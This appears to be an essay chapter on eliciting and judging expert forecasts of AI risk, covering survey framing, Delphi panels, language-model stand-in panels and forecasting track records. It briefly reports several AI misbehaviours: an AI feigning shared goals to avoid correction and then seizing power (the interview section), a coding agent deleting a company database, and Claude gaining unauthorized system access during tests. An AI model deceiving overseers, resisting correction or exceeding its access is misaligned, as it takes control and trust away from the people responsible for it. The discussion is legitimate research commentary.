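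In 2023, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities gave answers that put a 50% chance of machines mastering every task 34 years away. Those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away, although in theory the two formats describe the same belief. The first format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random to large groups, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the gap.

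The published dates combine both formats, so 2047 was a compromise between two quite different sets of answers. The dates also depend on analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves.

### Wording and the risk of extinction

Wording has had less effect on answers about extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The table shows the share who gave a probability of at least 10%.

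| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 41% |

The second version is a special case of the first, since advanced AI could also cause extinction while people were fully in control of it. Yet it got slightly higher answers, as the conjunction fallacy would predict. The difference of four percentage points could be due to chance, although the 2022 survey also had a higher median for the second version. The medians, 5% for the first version and 10% for the second, exaggerate the difference because people like round numbers and the middle of the answers happened to fall between two popular ones.

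In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers complained that the framing of the questions contributed to an alarmist result. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents gave similar answers to the three versions of the question, which supports AI Impacts on this point, but all three asked for an ordinary percentage.

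### From 2% to one in 30 million

A different format can have a far larger effect. Researchers running a tournament on existential risks also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, who helped lead the work, described the results in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. When asked for a percentage, the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events and their probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

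The survey changed the format and supplied the reference events at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed to the lower figure. That figure isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely.

Reference events can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that a person in the United States had less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. But this was a single guess, and human extinction lacks the good statistics available for sting deaths.

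As of 2024, Karger's team had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant a tiny probability when they wrote 5%. Someone who put the risk at 0.0001% and felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the others', though a mistake caused by unfamiliarity should be less common among them. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among AI researchers, but testing the format on them would give stronger evidence.

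### Do careful protocols remove these effects?

Defenders of structured elicitation reply that most of these results come from quick surveys. The precisely worded questions and group discussion in a protocol such as IDEA should reduce ambiguity and weaken the influence of any single story.

Training and practice also help. Tetlock and Gardner describe a test in *Superforecasting* (2015) of whether forecasters paid attention to deadlines. One group of ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance that Syria's Assad regime would fall within three months, and another gave 41% for six months. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the chance were 15% in each three-month period, the six-month figure would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, so the superforecasters allowed for most of the extra time.

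But knowing the subject does not seem to be enough. The doctors whose estimates added up to 164% were judging an ordinary medical case. AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to explain what they thought each one meant, but the large gaps among AI researchers remained. Even long and careful work can leave estimates unstable. In the eight-week project on AI risk, the concerned group's median answer to one question more than halved after longer thought.

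Giving every expert the same wording can also hide a wording effect. If a panel answers only the "occupations" question, its members may agree closely on a date decades later than the one they would have given if asked about tasks. Discussion won't reveal the problem unless someone thinks to ask the other question.

Careful organizers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" gives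 the same answer whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that share. The institute corrected its report.

Bouchard also suspected that the choice of scenarios influenced the answers, because even the slow one described considerable progress. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the panel could understand the phrase "best matching", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Because the survey used only one version of the question, neither could show how much the scenarios mattered. Murphy said the institute was adding tests of framing to later surveys.

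### Do wording effects reach interviews?

An interviewer can influence an answer without asking for a number. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. For others, the question used "hit". A week later, 32% of the students who heard "smashed into" and 14% of those who heard "hit" remembered seeing broken glass, although there was none in the film.

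Critical-decision interviews depend on this kind of memory. In the invented interview about the delayed release, the interviewer asked the evaluator what had first bothered her about the test result. This wording implies that something did bother her, so she might now remember mild curiosity as worry. "What did you notice?" would be less leading. The method gives some protection because the expert first tells the whole story in her own words, and the interviewer can compare that account with her later answers to the probes.

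Hypothetical probes such as "How could this have ended in disaster?" carry a further risk because the expert has to build a causal story to answer them, much like the students who explained an event in a patient's life. The story may reveal a weakness in the company's monitoring that nobody had noticed, but it may also make her more worried, so she could give a higher probability at the end of the interview than she would have given at the start.

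## What have studies of AI experts recorded?

A careful protocol requires a lot of work from experts, and its organizers then have to decide how to use the reasons the experts write down. Researchers studying AI risk have recently made different compromises. Some asked a few people many questions, some asked hundreds of people fewer questions, and some used language models instead of experts.

### Fifty estimates for one scenario

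Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much more damage criminals could do with help from AI. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same basic sum:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one of the scenarios, in which criminals extort money from small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for up to 50 estimates in total. The researchers defined each level by the hardest task the AI could solve in a standard hacking test. For example, an expert might have to estimate how many groups would attempt such attacks if the groups' AI could solve one particular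 task but nothing harder.

The study followed the IDEA protocol over two rounds. Experts gave four numbers and a written reason for each estimate, which came to as many as 200 numbers per expert per round. Between rounds, they discussed their disagreements in an online workshop run by superforecasters. Murray and colleagues write that the process takes weeks or months.

To shorten the list, Murray and colleagues skipped any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. Skipping these steps has little effect on the results, because even perfect AI help could multiply such a probability by at most 1.18. The remaining questions were still numerous and hard. If attackers might need the same kind of step several times, the expert had to combine all those occasions mentally into one probability. The researchers accept that this may have made the estimates worse.

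Two experts gave unusual answers. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, and the other gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. The researchers suspect that the first expert overlooked the baseline. Tiredness could explain both answers, but the second expert may instead have believed that better AI would make no difference to that quantity, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimates alone.

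The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the panel's average. The correlation was 0.80 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore disagreed with their colleagues without showing any extra doubt. They may have been right, because the panel's average could have been wrong.

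The experts' reasons informed the workshop, and the published report summarizes them, but the final calculation didn't use them. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, taking all the values in each run from the same expert. This kept the estimates of someone who expected a few costly attacks separate from those of someone who expected many attacks that caused small losses, whereas averaging the answers would have blended them. The result was a range of yearly losses in dollars, which doesn't show separately whether anyone was hurt.

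Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures partly to help experts pinpoint disagreements, which they say qualitative assessments alone cannot do. That claim is too strong, because the fire commander who gave up a burning building and the subordinate who wanted to save it knew what they disagreed about without any numbers. But numbers can show which of ten disagreements affects the total most, which is hard to judge from ten written arguments.

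### Can language models stand in for the panel?

Murray and colleagues used a language model instead of human experts for the other eight scenarios. If those were about as long as the one the nine experts worked on, covering all nine scenarios would have taken around 450 estimates from each expert in each round. They gave the model five invented professional profiles, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also ran the model on the scenario the experts had worked on.

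The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the right figure, or about one thirty-seventh. The experts' actual estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

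Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had language models carry out a whole Delphi study. Five simulated experts gave estimates and reasons, a simulated mediator summarized their arguments without attributing them, and the experts then revised their answers. A human study with three rounds usually takes three to four months, whereas researchers can repeat a simulated one whenever the evidence changes.

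Nobody knows the true probability of most AI harms, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking test and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

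This result is impressive, but the questions were fairly easy. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between estimates and true scores fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three tests. The models had relied on what they knew about particular agents. On one test, their largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent they had been shown. Most forecasts about future AI likewise concern systems more capable than any yet tested. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, so they were probably too narrow, as human experts' ranges often are.

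Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. The largest gaps were in long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Agreement is only modest evidence that either panel was right, because people and models may have learned from the same reports.

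The stated reasons helped explain one of the gaps. In the ransomware study, simulated and human experts gave systematically different answers to a question that was ambiguous about what to take for granted. Such ambiguity can change an estimate a lot, as with the expert who could truthfully put the risk of extinction at either 10% or 20%. Once Lorenz and Fritz had clarified the question, the estimates were consistent. A team that had used only human experts would have had to bring them back to answer the clarified question.

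The simulated experts also gave different reasons depending on the information they received. They extended patterns in the numbers when they saw only anonymous scores, but compared what the agents could do when they saw the agents' names.

A model's reasons are still a different kind of evidence from a person's. If a human evaluator says that the short test runs made her suspicious, she is describing something that happened, and an interviewer can look for the logs. A simulated evaluator can give an equally sensible reason, but there is no event behind it to check. Simulated panels may also be less varied than they appear. Murray and colleagues found that their five simulated profiles disagreed less than the human experts did, possibly just because one model wrote all five sets of answers.

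The model in their study also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although it had been told that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human panel as a whole did not make this mistake, possibly because the experts saw all the tasks side by side, which would have prompted them to give rising estimates.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to weapons, with 272 participants from 37 countries. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental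 harm.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They first did this assuming that nobody would introduce new safeguards specific to AI. The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

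The meaning of these figures depends on the definition of "catastrophic". The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below for the top three levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
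| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

Putting these harms on one scale implies a rate of exchange between them, which varies by level. At the bottom of the "substantial" level, one casualty counts the same as a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of the "catastrophic" level, a million deaths equal a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

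An average of 21% could therefore mean a 21% chance of mass death, a 21% chance of very expensive crime or a mixture of the two. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If the cost is $300 billion a year and AI adds 7%, the increase is $21 billion a year, or $105 billion over five years. An expert who added up the five years could call this catastrophic even if nobody died, while a colleague thinking of a single disaster would not. One participant complained that the survey did not make clear whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI.

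The researchers asked six experts to think aloud while completing a trial version. This produced no probabilities, but it helped the researchers correct a problem with the scale. The experts pointed out that the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophe was too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now counts as neither severe nor catastrophic.

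The 18 risks out of 24 also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. From the panel's averages alone, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk.

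Experts gave a second set of ratings, assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The researchers kept this description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The drop therefore suggests that the panel thought such efforts would help, but it doesn't show which policies they expected to work.

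### What the written comments revealed

Participants could explain their ratings in writing. In later rounds, they saw a summary written by a language model, followed by charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments. They could then change their ratings.

Some participants clearly read one another's reasons. The summary for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals mentioned a view that AI has no true goals. One participant quoted this and disagreed, citing a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks. Another changed their ratings for competition between AI developers after reading the comments, because they now thought that cutting corners could lead to many other disasters. These examples don't show how often reading others' reasons changed ratings.

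The comments also show that experts counted harm in different ways. One gave governance failures a 40% chance of causing catastrophe because such failures cause other harms, such as unsafe products. Another gave the lack of transparency only a small chance of causing harm because its effects belonged under other risks. Both approaches are sensible, but if experts rating the same risk differ in this way, the average of their answers doesn't estimate the probability of harm under either approach.

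Comments had the greatest effect on the results for AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer. They showed that some participants had considered harm to AI systems, which the scale did not cover, and others harm to people. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant. They still included it in their statement that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with new safeguards.

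All participants also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. The severity scale may have missed something participants cared about, or they may have worried more about risks outside their own field.

For publication, the researchers chose three to five comments on each risk that were clear and concrete, represented a pattern among several experts and did not duplicate one another. These criteria work well for illustrating what the panel thought but poorly for finding overlooked dangers, because a danger that only one person noticed would not represent a pattern. If the fire officer had written that a "sixth sense" made him leave the house, his comment would also have been too vague to include, but an interviewer could have asked him what he had noticed.

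### Stories of disaster from 17 interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report published by the research organization FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He prepared a list of questions but was free to vary them. He hoped to record ideas that people discussed over lunch but had never written down, many of them too vague for a survey.

The most common disaster story was an AI takeover. In this story, someone builds a capable AI whose goals differ slightly from its operator's. The AI may pretend to share the operator's goals so that nobody changes it, and it eventually seizes power to help achieve its own goals. Seven people accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. These counts are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone.

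People who thought a takeover was possible sometimes imagined quite different events. Nora Belrose expected it to involve a military AI, which would already control weapons. Alex Turner thought it would happen only if a person ordered it.

Other stories had no takeover in the usual sense. Daniel Filan described an economy run by AI systems that gradually stops needing people, who end up in something like a wildlife reserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that banks, courts and other institutions would adopt AI systems that do not reliably follow social and legal rules. People would stop trusting these institutions, much as customers abandon a failing bank, and the economy could collapse. Her story is hard to match to one of the 24 risks in the Delphi study because it involves governance, unreliable systems and the loss of human control.

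In at least one case, numbers added information to the stories. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, lasting inequality at about 5%. Both stories sounded serious, and the figures showed which worried her more. But many participants had little confidence in their estimates of existential disaster, and many complained that the question was unhelpful because it only mattered that the probability was not zero. That is a weak reason to refuse a number, since risks of 0.1% and 20% would justify very different amounts of spending.

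Many participants were so unsure about the future that McLean often had to press them for a "plausible-sounding vignette". Four leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story. A story that an expert tells only because the interviewer insists may be no closer to her real opinion than a percentage she invents on request.

McLean warns that there were probably "a whole bunch of framing effects that I did not control for". He asked participants for the most likely way a disaster could happen before asking how probable a disaster was. Explaining how an event could happen tends to make it seem more likely, so this order may have raised the estimates. Participants also interpreted the questions differently, and some called his definition of human-level AI "dumb" and answered a question they liked better. An interviewer at least hears such objections, whereas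 Field's survey asked people to agree or disagree with fixed statements. McLean also spoke only to people who already took existential risk from AI fairly seriously, so the range of stories is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

### How these questions differ from critical-decision probes

The accounts from these interviews differ in kind from those a critical-decision interview produces. The second column below lists that method's probes, adapted to an AI evaluator.

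| What the 17 experts had to answer | What a critical-decision interviewer might ask |
|---|---|
| What will the first human-level AI probably look like? | What did you think you were dealing with at that point? |
| What is the most likely way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe? | What did you notice, and what did you expect to happen next? |
| What is the probability of such a catastrophe? | How confident were you in your information? |
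| Which research or other activity would reduce the risk most? | What else could you have done, and why did you decide against it? |
| What big mistakes has the AI safety community made? | What did you misjudge, and what might a beginner have missed? |

McLean's questions are mostly about the future of the world, and he told participants to rely on their own picture of it. Only the question about a whole community's mistakes is about the past. Participants therefore mostly gave commentary, whereas a critical-decision interviewer would have asked about a decision they had made themselves. Their answers show how they thought a disaster could happen, but not which signs would make them stop a release.

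This difference is partly unavoidable, since there is no past existential catastrophe to ask about. But some of the same experts may have tested models or dealt with smaller failures. A critical-decision interview about those cases could show whether the dangers the experts describe in general terms affect what they look for in practice.

### Evidence comparing the two methods

None of these four studies used critical-decision interviews with AI evaluators, incident responders or red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and none used both a critical-decision interview and a probability protocol with the same experts. They therefore cannot show which method reveals more dangers or leads to better decisions about AI.

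The Delphi study comes closest to a comparison, because the same people gave ratings and reasons. Their comments revealed misunderstandings that could not be seen in the ratings, which is good evidence for collecting both. But participants wrote the comments to explain their ratings of a list of risks that somebody else had drawn up, and no interviewer asked them what they had noticed or rejected. An interview about a real case might have produced quite different reasons, or much the same ones with more effort.

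A fair test would use both methods with one group of evaluators. Half would start with the interview and half with the probabilities, because telling a story can raise a later estimate, and giving an estimate can influence the story told to justify it. Researchers could then count the dangers and safeguards each method brought out, and score the probabilities on questions that can be settled within a year or two. With only nine people, as in the cybersecurity panel, one or two unusual experts could decide the result.

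## When do experts' judgements of AI risk deserve trust?

An expert can give a clear interview or a carefully elicited probability and still be wrong. How far to trust her judgement depends largely on how she learned what she knows. Psychologists have a fairly clear account of when experience makes people skilled rather than just confident.

### A regular environment and practice with feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions worked, such as fire officers. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain cues that indicate what is happening, and enough practice, with good feedback, for the expert to learn those cues.

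A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, which fire commanders can learn to notice with experience. Share traders have no such signs to learn from, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still involve chance. For example, good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at recognizing a favourable bet.

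People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. An evaluator who has read five reports based on one flawed test may therefore feel surer than someone who has read only one. Narrative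 judgements are especially prone to this problem because a persuasive account is one whose parts fit together.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. An AI evaluator could be excellent at telling a broken test from a weak model but have no special insight into what criminals will do with the model, so it makes more sense to decide whether to trust her on each kind of question separately.

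### How much feedback do AI experts get?

Decisions about a single model come closest to meeting the two conditions. An evaluator reads logs and repeats tests, and often learns within days whether a suspicion was right. The evaluator in the invented interview about the delayed release suspected a technical fault on Tuesday and had good evidence for it by Wednesday.

She gets much less feedback on the release decision. If she blocks a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. She also learns little when a model she approves causes no serious harm, because such harm is rare enough that most reckless approvals would turn out well too.

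Experts can also learn of failures late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. That incident dated from January, so anyone who had thought the January tests were safe was falsely reassured for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which suggests that companies can improve their feedback by putting enough effort into looking for it.

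Experts get little feedback on their forecasts of whether specified harms will occur within a few years. A cybersecurity specialist sees many ordinary attacks and can learn how criminals choose victims. But she can check her forecast about a billion-dollar AI-assisted attack before the end of 2029 only once, perhaps years after she made it. She can practise by forecasting smaller attacks over shorter periods, but this helps only as far as the large attack resembles the small ones.

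Experts get no feedback on their predictions of human extinction. Kahneman and Klein write that without opportunities to learn, a valid intuition can only be due to luck or magic. This is a good reason to ignore anyone's gut feeling about extinction, whether alarming or comforting. But this applies to intuition, and people can also reason about events that nobody has experienced, as astronomers do about asteroid impacts. An expert on extinction therefore has to rely on arguments, and others have to judge her by them.

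### Do fast-changing models make experience worthless?

Even an evaluator with good feedback learns from models that her company will soon replace. She found the short test runs suspicious because models that can't do a task usually keep trying. But a newer model might stop early because it has recognized that it can't do the task, and her cue would then mislead her. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts do better when the things they judge stay the same.

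The tests can also become less useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of a company report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have "saturated". Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can't distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. An evaluator who spent two years learning to interpret those scores now has much less use for that skill.

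Other parts of her experience should last longer. Disks will still fill up, and companies will still be tempted to accept a convenient result. Criminals will probably still prefer victims who can pay. Kahneman and Klein also count the ability to recognize an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise. An evaluator who says "I haven't seen a model do this before" may be more useful than one who always offers an interpretation.

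Rapid change therefore weakens but doesn't eliminate the case for trusting experts' judgements about single models. A company could measure the effect by having evaluators predict the results of follow-up tests before running them. If their predictions get worse with each new model, their experience is going out of date.

### The record of political experts

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that this made Tetlock wonder what "expert" meant. He began collecting political experts' forecasts and comparing them with events. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers.

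Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to predict. They ask readers to imagine the 20th century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been born a girl. Their conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because experts could also fail if the patterns exist but nobody gets enough feedback to learn them. Tetlock's foxes forecast better than his hedgehogs, which would be odd if nothing were predictable. His superforecasters later did well on questions about world politics, although most of those questions closed within months.

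### The record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks included short-run questions that have since been settled. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across the settled questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, and no clear link between people's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

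In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
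| Human working time of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

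Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most people did, yet he gave only a 7% chance of the mathematical breakthrough by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

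This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but weaker evidence about which people to trust. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of his own were informal remarks. The misses also have much the same cause. Someone who wrongly expected progress to slow down would get mathematics, programming and revenue all wrong, so six bad forecasts may come from a single mistake.

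### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Forecasters were more accurate about AI's effects on the world than about its abilities. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Knowing how quickly AI will improve is therefore not enough to predict what it will do to society, let alone whether it will kill everyone. Someone who predicted the FrontierMath score has shown some understanding of AI progress, but not of whether very capable systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

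Skill at one kind of question may not transfer to another, even a fairly similar one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question was. People may transfer their skills better than those systems did, but estimates of long-run AI risk are largely conditional judgements, and few of the conditions have ever been met.

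Short-run results can still count against a particular argument. Suppose someone puts extinction by 2100 at 0.1% mainly because she expects AI to stay weak for centuries. In the eight-week project on AI disagreement, the median skeptic thought AI would not replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. Her reasons for expecting such slow progress may also imply that AI will not solve major open problems in mathematics before the 2050s. If AI solves them sooner, she should revise those reasons. A skeptic who expected rapid progress but thinks people will keep control of AI would have no reason to change her mind.

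### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these difficulties make estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe too unreliable for governments to use in setting policy (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

They start from the political principle that a government restricting people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. A probability alone is not such a reason. If the two authors announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for their evidence.

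Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The most common is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this problem affects every forecast of an unusual event to some degree.

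A forecaster can also calculate an event's probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' rationales, they found speculation that anyone might come up with, such as an AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

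### Could a track record justify the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past successes don't support a forecaster's unexplained estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and nobody can wait to see whether the estimate was right. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people for exaggerating tiny risks.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score, an organizer would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

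The conclusion that nobody could detect such exaggeration is too strong. If both people answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect it under either scoring rule. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none happens, she has probably exaggerated. But the 300 events would have to be ones that can be settled quickly, such as unusual accidents, and being right about those may not make anyone right about extinction. The argument about unfamiliar events is therefore stronger than the argument about scoring.

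Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also encourage high answers, because someone who considers 0.01% and 10% equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by giving the average, about 5%. However, a cost-benefit calculation should use the average too, so the effect of scoring rules doesn't show that the figure is too high for policy.

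### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that extinction forecasts may be useful to researchers and private companies. They also support forecasting AI's test scores and economic effects, because those forecasts can be checked. The forecasts Todd examined were often badly wrong, but the errors became clear in less than two years.

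Todd's results do count against another of their claims, that governments giving any weight to extinction forecasts should prefer superforecasters' forecasts over those of AI experts. Their reason is that trained forecasters have done better than specialists in the past, but Todd found that superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting recent AI progress.

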